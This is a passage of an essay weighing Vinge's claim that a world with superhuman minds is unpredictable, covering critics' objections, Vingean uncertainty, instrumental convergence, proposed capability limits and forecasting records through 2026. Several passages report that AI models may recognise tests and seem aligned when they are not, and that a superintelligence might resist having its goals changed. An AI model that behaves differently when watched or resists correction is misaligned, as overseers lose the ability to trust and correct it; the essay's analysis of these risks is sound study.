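If all four premises are true, people cannot predict what will happen once superhuman minds exist. Few of Vinge's critics in 1998 doubted that such minds would exist eventually, so the critics concentrated on the other premises.

### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge liked to explain the gap in understanding by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. If a time machine brought Twain to the twenty-first century, somebody could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. Earlier inventions had consequences that people didn't expect but could understand once they came. Vinge thought that with superhuman minds, people would be in the goldfish's position. In the interview that Elon University preserves, he called the rise of humanity within the animal kingdom the closest analogy.

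Vinge expected so wide a gap because superhuman minds might exchange information far faster than people can through speech and writing, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink. Human minds are separate and keep roughly the same capacity for life, and he suspected that even good and evil, as people understand them, depend on both facts.

The goldfish comparison is about understanding an explanation, but the argument is about prediction, and each is possible without the other. Twain could not have predicted the mobile phone, but he would have understood one within minutes. A goldfish can learn to expect food when a hand appears above the tank, though it will never understand why people keep goldfish.

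Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 discussion, made a similar point using insects. A butterfly has a simple built-in model of the world, in which a person is a large animal to avoid. The model works well enough, since people sometimes try to catch butterflies. Fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive alongside people without knowing anything about them. Finney concluded that people might predict some simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

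This is less comforting than it sounds, because a butterfly can cope with a person who walks towards it but cannot foresee the human decisions that affect it most. Butterflies die out locally when farmers plough up a meadow or spray insecticide, and a butterfly cannot predict either from its model.

### Whether superhuman minds would decide what happens

In his 1993 paper, Vinge argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would not be their tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, replied in 1998 that such a machine need not be their master either. He called an AI dominant if it seized control of every area where people care about being in charge, and he thought it far from certain that a superintelligence would do so. It might lack the ability or the inclination, and he gave the example of the physicist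 Richard Feynman, who never ran for president.

Nielsen's other example, which he admitted was rather extreme, was people and bacteria. Both have a good claim to dominate the Earth, depending on the definition, and they mostly don't compete for the same things. If superintelligent machines wanted things that people don't need, large parts of human life might carry on much as before and be no harder to predict than now.

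Vinge liked the comparison. He thought superhuman minds might live near people, who might mistake them for another force of nature. The most capable minds might prefer to live elsewhere, perhaps on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" might be stuck on Earth with everybody else.

Bacteria also show that one form of life can transform another's world without trying to rule it. Sewers and air travel have changed where bacteria live and how far they spread, though the people responsible mostly wanted cleaner streets and easier travel. Nielsen's doubt about dominance therefore weakens Vinge's argument less than it first seems to, because superhuman minds could make the human future hard to predict just by affecting it heavily while pursuing other goals.

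### Limits that apply to any mind

Nielsen also asked what it means to call the future unpredictable. For Nielsen, people can predict something about the future if they have grounds for considering some possibilities more probable than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. If the future were completely unpredictable, people would have to give every possibility the same probability.

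Assigning equal probabilities to all possibilities gives different results depending on how one divides them up. Someone who considers only "people survive" and "people die out" gives survival a 50% chance. If she splits survival into survival on Earth only, in space only, and in both, she has four possibilities, and survival gets 75%. If she knows nothing about which outcome is more likely, she has no reason to prefer one division over the other.

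Nielsen thought people could rule out some futures in advance, because no mind can break the laws of physics. If a superintelligence appeared on Earth tomorrow, it could not affect a planet fifty light years away for at least fifty years, because nothing travels faster than light. People can also find new limits without knowing what future technology will look like. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only elementary facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s.

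Mathematics also limits what a superintelligence could do. Nielsen's example is a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of a logic circuit from a compressed description of it. A short description can specify a circuit with more components than there are atoms in the universe. Computer scientists have proved that no conventional computer can solve the problem efficiently in every case, so a superintelligence running on such computers could not either.

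In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. If the errors double every day, a superintelligence with measurements a million times more accurate than anyone else's could forecast only about 20 days further ahead, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. AI Impacts concludes that there is a low ceiling on skill at this kind of prediction, although the statistics of such a system may still be predictable.

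These examples show that people can know something about a world with superintelligence, but they are weak objections to Unpredictability, because Bostrom's definition makes an exception for what follows directly from physics. Nielsen himself was unsure how much anyone could say about future social, political and economic institutions, which are what most people who ask about the singularity want to know about.

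### Whether people are like goldfish

Robin Hanson's objection goes further because it concerns minds as well as matter. He argued that a goldfish fails to understand people mainly because it cannot think abstractly about anything. He rejected the idea that creatures at every level of intelligence find those well above them incomprehensible. In his view, the large step came when the ancestors of modern humans acquired general language, which let them express almost any idea.

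Theories of computation make a similar distinction. A pocket calculator can do only what its makers built into it, but a slow general-purpose computer can run any program that a fast one can, if it has enough time and memory. If human thought is general in the same way, a superhuman mind might be hard but not impossible to understand. Hanson cited quantum computers, which people had learned a great deal about after only a few years of serious work. He added that no one person has to understand everything, because groups already manage systems that none of their members could handle alone.

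However, enough time and memory is a demanding condition. If an AI model performs a trillion calculations to produce a single word, a person doing one calculation a second would need about 32,000 years to reproduce them, and would probably still not understand why the model produced that word. Hanson makes a good case that people could follow an explanation of what a superhuman mind had done if somebody found a short enough one, but a forecast also has to be ready before the event.

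Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, only an intuition. How far people could follow a superhuman mind may depend on the subject. Davidmanheim (2025), in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, points out that superhuman chess is still chess, so people can watch the program AlphaZero play and see what it is doing, however alien its style. He is less sure about move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move might be impossible to explain in an expert's terms, or it might just belong to a new style that experts have since learned to understand.

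### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess also provides the best argument for the premise that only an equal mind can predict what another mind does. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not always have predicted its moves themselves. They could have run a second copy to find out the moves, but then the copy would have been doing the predicting.

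This reasoning holds for exact moves but not for results. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He cannot predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will reach the airport because he knows that his friend wants to get him there and drives well enough to do it. Likewise, he expects Kasparov to beat an ordinary grandmaster, although he could not tell one player's moves from the other's. Vinge's argument assumes that we can't predict what happens without predicting what the superhuman minds do, but in both of these examples the result can be predicted without predicting the individual actions.

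Elo ratings make the difference precise. If a player leads by D points, the expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is:

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 400 points, E is about 0.91. If there are no draws, the stronger player would win a ten-game match about 999 times out of 1,000. If a spectator could guess each of that player's moves correctly half the time, which would be quite good, they would get every move right in a 40-move game about once in a trillion games. A larger lead makes the winner even easier to predict, but it doesn't make the moves easier to predict.

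Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way people become less confident of what a mind will do, but more confident of what it will achieve, as the mind becomes more intelligent. It illustrates this with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent writes down how likely she thinks every legal move is. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using those probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue.

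If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought unlikely, she has probably overlooked something and her prospects are worse than she thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So in believing that Deep Blue plays well, she has information that no list of probabilities for its next move contains.

Chess is an easy case, though, because everyone knows what counts as winning and which moves are legal. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a modern program can make moves a novice would never imagine, but the novice knows it won't knock over the board. Nobody has a list of what a superintelligence could do in the outside world. According to Arbital, a less capable mind can be just as unpredictable if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to handle.

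Predictions of this kind also leave open everything the goal doesn't determine. We can't tell from "Kasparov wins" which pieces will survive. The passenger knows that the car will reach the airport, but a cyclist on a side street can't tell from that whether it will cross her path. Vingean uncertainty is fairly reassuring if people are in the passenger's position, with a superintelligence working towards something they asked for. If their fate is incidental to its goal, they are in the cyclist's position, and Vinge's pessimism is much closer to the truth.

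### Values as a guide to the future

Bostrom's practical objection is that total unpredictability would leave nobody with a reason to steer the outcome. This does not prove Unpredictability false, since an inconvenient claim can be true. But anyone who works to make the arrival of superintelligence go well has to reject Unpredictability, and Vinge came close to doing so. He wrote that if the transition were slow, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

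Bostrom also argued that someone who knew the first superintelligence's values could predict roughly where the world was heading. He reasoned that people will create it, so they should be able to influence its values, and that advanced technology will let it make the world conform to them. He thought there might be only a few plausible sets of values, those of the people likely to be most influential at the time. Each set would put history on a "track" towards the state of the world that best satisfied it.

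He saw some limits to this. Someone might know that a superintelligence wants as much pleasure in the universe as possible without knowing which arrangement of matter would produce it, or what such extreme pleasure would feel like. In that sense, he granted, people might be like goldfish. But he did not expect a superintelligence to revolt and choose a worthier purpose, because a mind need not have human psychology. It could be content to spend its existence turning matter into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anybody would build it that way.

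In 1998 Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake, but such mistakes now look easy to make and hard to detect. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher warns that AI models are getting so good at recognising their situation that people can no longer test them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. The researcher expects models to seem aligned more and more often, even when they are not. If so, the makers of a superintelligence could be confident but mistaken about its values, and forecasts based on the values they assumed would be wrong too.

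Even then, people might predict its methods. Instrumental convergence is the idea that minds with very different final goals will want many of the same means, such as energy, money or their own survival. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. People who found superconducting cables in it could guess that it moved electricity efficiently, because that is useful for many purposes. Bostrom used similar reasoning to predict that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a large fraction of the speed of light.

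The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the idea with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He imagined a rational agent whose basic desires are random and asked whether it would tend to choose some kinds of action over others. He found that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, protect its existing desires and favour choices that give it more options later.

Simple cases show why two of these arise. An agent that can choose A, B or a coin toss between them never does better with the toss than with the one it prefers. Suppose another agent can take outcome A now, or wait and then pick B or C. If its desires are random, each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, so it waits two times out of three. With a hundred outcomes to pick from later, it waits about 99% of the time.

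Gallow found no general tendency towards self-preservation, self-improvement or gathering resources, although all three are on the usual list. Gathering resources often keeps later choices open, as defenders of the list can reply, but someone who steals money and goes to prison has fewer choices than before. Real AI systems also get their goals from training, so random desires may be a poor model of them. Instrumental goals seem to support some broad forecasts, such as that a superintelligence will avoid having its goals changed. They give much weaker grounds for predicting that it will seize everything within reach, and none for predicting in detail what will happen in the years that follow.

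### How much Vinge conceded

Vinge's fallback position was that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He called this the mild form of his claim and still thought it very credible. His intuition continued to favour the strong form, despite the growing appeal of what he called a "more level-headed view". He could imagine a superhuman creature whose extraordinarily good intuition drew on vast amounts of information below the level of awareness, but whose final decisions were made by a part that might not be much deeper than a human being.

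According to the strong version of the argument, people living before superhuman minds exist can have no grounds except physics for thinking one later outcome more likely than another. According to the weak version, they can have some other grounds, but their forecasts will be vaguer and less reliable than forecasts of earlier technical change.

Vinge's own practice fits only the weak version. In *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list (Vinge, 1998), he wrote that he enjoyed speculating about the world after the singularity, usually after admitting that he had no business doing so. His speculation produced conflicting scenarios, but he regarded some "as more likely than others", which counts as prediction under Nielsen's definition.

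The strong version seems false, because someone who knows a mind's goals and abilities can reasonably predict what it will achieve without predicting how. The weak version is probably true, most clearly for the methods a superhuman mind would use and for side effects that its goals don't determine. But it is a much less dramatic claim, and people could have made a similar one about the steam engine.

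In *Singularity*, an earlier message to the list, Hanson (1998) found it hard to object to the weaker wording and treated timing as the point in dispute. He wrote that most thoughtful people would admit that if their descendants survived and kept improving their technology for a billion years, the result would be very difficult to envision. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AI was only decades away and that the same transformation could take place within a few years of its arrival. On this reading, the claim that needs defending is the speed of the transformation, which returns the argument to Verticality.

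Vinge did not hold to his concession. After he retired from teaching, he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reproduces a 2008 interview in which Vinge said he believed more strongly than most people that we cannot see beyond the event horizon. He said a goldfish could not understand what he and the interviewer were doing that afternoon. Anyone who cites Vinge on this point therefore has to specify whether they mean his concession or his later statements, in which he did not answer Hanson.

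### A limit on how far AI outstrips people

People could decide not to build much smarter minds yet, instead of trying to predict them. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a proposal of this kind in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and to pass each new threshold only after showing they have sufficient safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they argue that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety grows "and as human capabilities grow".

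The main reason they give is control. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". In his December interview, Altman gave predictability as a further reason. Sanders reports that he connected it with control, saying that things people cannot understand "may also be harder for us to control".

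The proposal is compatible with nearly everything Vinge believed about superhuman minds. If AI stays close enough to people in ability for them to follow what it does and overrule it, people still decide what happens, and his argument doesn't apply. But Altman and Brockman disagree with Bostrom's 1998 view that a superintelligence with its makers' values would make the future easier to predict. The chess example partly supports each side. When the goal is known, a wider gap in ability makes the result more certain, so limiting the gap would not help people predict the result. It would help them predict methods and side effects, and make them better able to notice that the goal was wrong.

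Any such limit needs a measure of the gap, and this is the weakest part of the proposal. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects that people who build AI talk about amounts of intelligence although nobody has shown that it comes in amounts. Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is a definite number, but it is a poor way to compare AI with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse at guessing the next fragment of a text than fairly small language models, and those models did not threaten human control of the future. Perplexity also doesn't measure how well people can predict the model, which is the concern here.

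A more relevant part of the proposal, as Constantin reports it, is that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Companies could test this without a scale of intelligence by asking people to forecast how a new model will behave in unfamiliar situations, then checking the forecasts. They could stop development if the forecasts became much worse from one model to the next. A model that recognised the test could still behave differently afterwards, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

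Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because having to demonstrate safeguards before each step could slow a company down even if the limits kept rising. However, no company can breach the first limit until somebody sets it.

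## How forecasts have fared as AI progress has sped up

If people's models of the world stop working as AI becomes more capable, forecasts should already be getting worse, starting with those on the subjects that AI changes most. Tournaments and expert panels have recorded enough forecasts since 2022 to partly check this.

Forecasts can fail in three ways. A forecaster may get the date wrong, expecting in 2050 what happens in 2026. She may get the order wrong, expecting AI to take over office work before it makes mathematical discoveries when the discoveries come first. Or she may lack the concepts needed to describe the outcome. Nobody in 1800 could have made even a bad estimate of the number of websites in 2000, because nobody would have understood the question. Vinge claimed that people lack the concepts for a world with superhuman minds, so errors about dates or order alone don't confirm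 his claim.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasting outcomes related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics and trying to change each other's minds. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptionally good record of predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

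Forecasters were asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table uses figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* to show the probabilities each group had assigned to this outcome and to three test results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
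|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The superforecasters did worse on every row, but their four mistakes were hardly independent. The same improvement in language models raised all the scores, so anyone who underestimated it would have been wrong on all four.

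People became less sceptical as the Olympiad approached. Days before the 2025 contest, traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, put AI's chance of gold by the end of the year at 45%.

Forecasters also made large errors in the opposite direction on subjects that had little to do with AI. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000. So a large error about a new technology is not by itself a sign that AI has made the future harder to predict.

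Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned quantities that change slowly, or unlikely events that did not happen.

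### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

The tournament closed a month before ChatGPT appeared, which partly excuses its participants' errors. Members of a later panel had seen nearly three years of rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel, LEAP, in which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts every month, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

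For LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 of the experts considered whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one. Later waves covered coding and METR's time horizon, measured at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The table combines results from these waves with outcomes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

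| Question | Asked | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium problem | August–September 2025 | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 2025 | Experts: 33% by the end of 2030 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
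| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Before July 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The 10% in the first row probably understates how likely the experts thought a solution was. The Clay institute must wait at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and many who gave low figures said this rule nearly ruled out 2027 whatever AI achieved. The experts also disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least even odds by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

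Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most members but still too cautious. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems with known answers, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. One was *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding and becomes superintelligent within about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 65% of the pace, a development due in 12 months takes about 18 months. But the scenario underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was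 at about $65 billion.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 was more accurate. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI. Forecasts a year ahead were therefore still informative on some questions in 2025, although the programming forecast in the table was wrong within months.

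### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the view that AI progress has stayed predictable. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, compared with an earlier record of four in a year.

Before the AI results, AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimated that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half were still open a century after being proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 out of every 100 open problems in six months. The count of 32 is about 90 times higher. This ratio is only rough, because the two lists contain different problems and AI Impacts warns of biases in its own.

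Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that on 6 October OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given its model. A forecaster who had known in advance that one problem in eleven would be solved at least in part would still not have known which ones. One of the results was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens writes that he had thought it "complete science fiction".

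The full Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's Claude models. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof the next day with several different checkers.

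In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hardly any standing forecast was close. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI first solving a problem of this kind. In July 2025 *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, another Manifold market, put the chance of this happening from 2025 to 2029 at 31%, while a second market with the same title put it at 55%. Each had only around 50 traders, which may explain the large gap. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) asked when an AI working independently would solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a journal, and the median answer was December 2035.

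Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the Metaculus estimate for the Riemann hypothesis itself was in the 2040s in July 2026 and at 2035 just before the announcement. He adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 only a month before.

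Claude did no better. When asked for the chance of such a proof within 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Its answer was close to the 0.08% implied by a half-life of 100 years, which is what the historical record would suggest if AI had made no difference to mathematics.

The reasons people gave in 2025 are more informative than the dates they predicted. Panel members who thought a solution to a Millennium Prize problem unlikely told LEAP that it would take deep conceptual breakthroughs and that AI could only apply known techniques. Those who thought it likely often cited a January 2025 remark by the head of Google DeepMind, who said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, within a year or a year and a half. The sceptics mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. He was wrong about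 who would solve one first, but his timing was off by only a couple of months.

Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, a real-money market on whether anybody would settle P versus NP before 2028 went from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz considers the move an overreaction, though he also thinks the 5% was too low. Such a large move in response to a proof about prime numbers suggests that traders had little idea which problems are hard for AI.

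### What stayed predictable

AI's effect on the wider economy has been close to what forecasters expected. Todd notes that most of them predicted no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and by October 2026 there had been none. Most forecasters expected about 4% of work tasks to be done with AI help at the end of 2025. The actual share was 5.7%, a small miss compared with those in the mathematics forecasts.

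In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one panel member compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. Driverless cars, for example, can improve quickly, but companies have to introduce them city by city and deal with one regulation after another. Mathematical proofs avoid these delays because they need no permits and a computer can check them as soon as they are finished.

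Still, the economic forecasts have not had a hard test. Anyone who assumed that 2026 would resemble 2025 would also have been about right on output and employment, without understanding why the economy responds slowly. That assumption will fail only if the economy starts to change quickly.

Forecasters seem to have extrapolated METR's time horizon from the wrong trend. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, the long-run rate for METR's better-known 50% horizon, it would reach about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was the experts' median forecast. If it doubled every three and a half months, as the 50% horizon has among recent models, it would reach nearly eight hours. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd's prediction of six hours by the end of the year looked on track in October.

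He blames his earlier errors on the same choice. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the old rate, so he often guessed halfway between the two, and the faster rate continued. Results from the 2022 tournament also favoured extending trends, but a forecaster who extends a trend has to decide how far back it goes. If the trend has just changed, that decision affects the forecast more than anything else does.

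### Whether AI forecasters can see further

AI might extend the prediction horizon by forecasting better than people do. Since 2024, Metaculus has tested whether it forecasts better by giving the same questions to ten professional forecasters and to a team of the best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means equally good.

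| Period | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals beat every program. Other tests also indicate that the gap has nearly closed. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind after AI programs took five of the top ten places on the August leaderboard of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and programs.

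AI that equals the best human forecasters makes their level of foresight cheap, though it doesn't let anyone see further ahead than they could. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A city council or a small charity could now plan with forecasts about as good as any available, so its prediction horizon may well move outward, even if nobody else's does.

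Alexander also says that researchers still need to learn how well AI does on unusual questions, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Forecasts about the distant future are even harder to test, because researchers have to wait for the answers. They can instead ask an AI to forecast past events as if it didn't know the outcomes, but it may have learned them in training or may find them through web searches. *AI forecasting in 2026* expresses distrust of claims of AI superiority that rest on such tests.

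To extend the prediction horizon, forecasting would also have to improve faster than AI speeds up change. Suppose a planner can foresee the amount of change that now takes ten years. If AI doubles the pace of change, she can see only five years ahead, and she would have to foresee twice as much change to see ten years ahead again. AI could therefore improve everyone's forecasts and still bring the prediction horizon closer.

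### Dates, order and concepts

Nearly all the failed forecasts since 2022 were wrong about when something would happen. Forecasters knew what an Olympiad gold medal was, and mathematicians had known for more than 160 years what the Riemann hypothesis stated. Santens could describe the result he had thought was science fiction, even though he hadn't expected to see it.

Some forecasts also got the order of events wrong. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making discoveries, but AI reached 94% on FrontierMath in the same month that it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. In November 2025, a Metaculus page by isinlor (2020) listed forecasts that somebody would solve the next Millennium problem in 2031 and that an AI working alone would do so in 2035. Forecasters apparently expected human mathematicians to solve it first, though the second question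 also required publication in a journal, which would explain some of the gap.

A more disputed case is a 2024 remark by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, which Häggström quotes. Sutherland said that if AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". He seems to have expected serious trouble before AI found a proof, but when it did, employment had barely changed. Häggström would say that the trouble is still to come. He thinks the proof suggests that AI may be able to start recursive self-improvement within months.

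The Riemann proof comes closest to a failure of concepts. The Lean version runs to 17 million lines, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls it unreadable to humans. Claude's explanation of it exceeds 250,000 pages, which would take about 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. For now, people know that the hypothesis is true but, rather like Vinge's goldfish, cannot follow the whole argument.

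But mathematicians do understand parts of the proof. Alpöge says it descends from an older argument by Stepanov, names the new ideas it adds and expects others to simplify it massively. Roman Sauer, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the October solutions to two very different problems. The proof is too long for anybody to have read, but nobody has shown that it contains an idea people cannot understand.

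Forecasters had some trouble with the phrase "solved by AI". Alpöge chose the approach and Claude far outpaced him near the end, so the proof fell between an AI's unaided work and a person's work with a clever tool. A trader on *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI*, a Manifold market that stood at 24% in April 2025, had already complained of a "wide gray zone" between the two.

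Forecasting tournaments and panels could hardly have detected the lack of concepts that Vinge expected, because someone has to write each question in advance and specify what would count as a yes. An outcome nobody could describe would never become a question, so it would never appear in the scores. Researchers might do better by asking people for open-ended descriptions of the world five years ahead, then checking how much of what later mattered was missing from all of them.

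Every forecast so far is also about a world without superintelligence, while Vinge's claim is about the world after it. A physicist who had tested Newton's mechanics only on slow particles would not have known how badly it fails near the speed of light. Human forecasts could likewise be good until shortly before superintelligence and useless afterwards. They could also be poor already and get no worse once it arrives.

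Good short-term forecasters can't settle the question of long-term risk either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

Forecasting records could eventually show whether AI progress is becoming harder to predict, but researchers would need to ask similar questions every year, at the same distances ahead, and check whether the errors grow. The existing misses suggest it may be, since the 2022 forecasts failed over three years and some of the 2025 ones failed within months. But the questions and the forecasters differed, and people remember surprises better than forecasts that came true. The next set of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030.

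## Criticism of singularity talk as religion and as rhetoric

Many critics of the technological singularity object to how people talk about it, rather than to a predicted date or growth rate. They say the talk resembles religion, distracts from present problems or discourages people from thinking about the future. Knowing whether or when superintelligence will arrive would not settle whether these criticisms are right.

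### Transcendence by technology

In the 1998 discussion of Vinge's idea, the novelist David Brin placed the idea in a long tradition. For most of history, he wrote, people hoped to reach a higher state through prayer, moral behaviour or mental discipline. He used the name "techno-transcendentalism" for the newer belief that knowledge and skill will get them there. His examples include Marxism, Freud's psychology, eugenics, the promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter and the space colonies proposed in the 1970s. He noticed that such hopes often come with contempt for ordinary society.

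None of the movements on the list delivered what its followers expected, which is a reason for caution. But Brin himself thought a singularity highly likely, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He meant that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that only a rapid growth in wisdom could prevent disaster. Wanting to avoid disaster is not evidence that a wiser civilisation is coming, so his conclusion is a fair example of the habit he described.

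The best-known comparison of the singularity with religion is a joke, "the rapture of the nerds". The Rapture, in some Christian traditions, is the moment near the end of the world when believers rise to heaven. People usually credit the joke to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, who used a version of it in *The Cassini Division* (1998). Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* makes a similar comparison, calling the singularity science fiction's "faith-based initiative".

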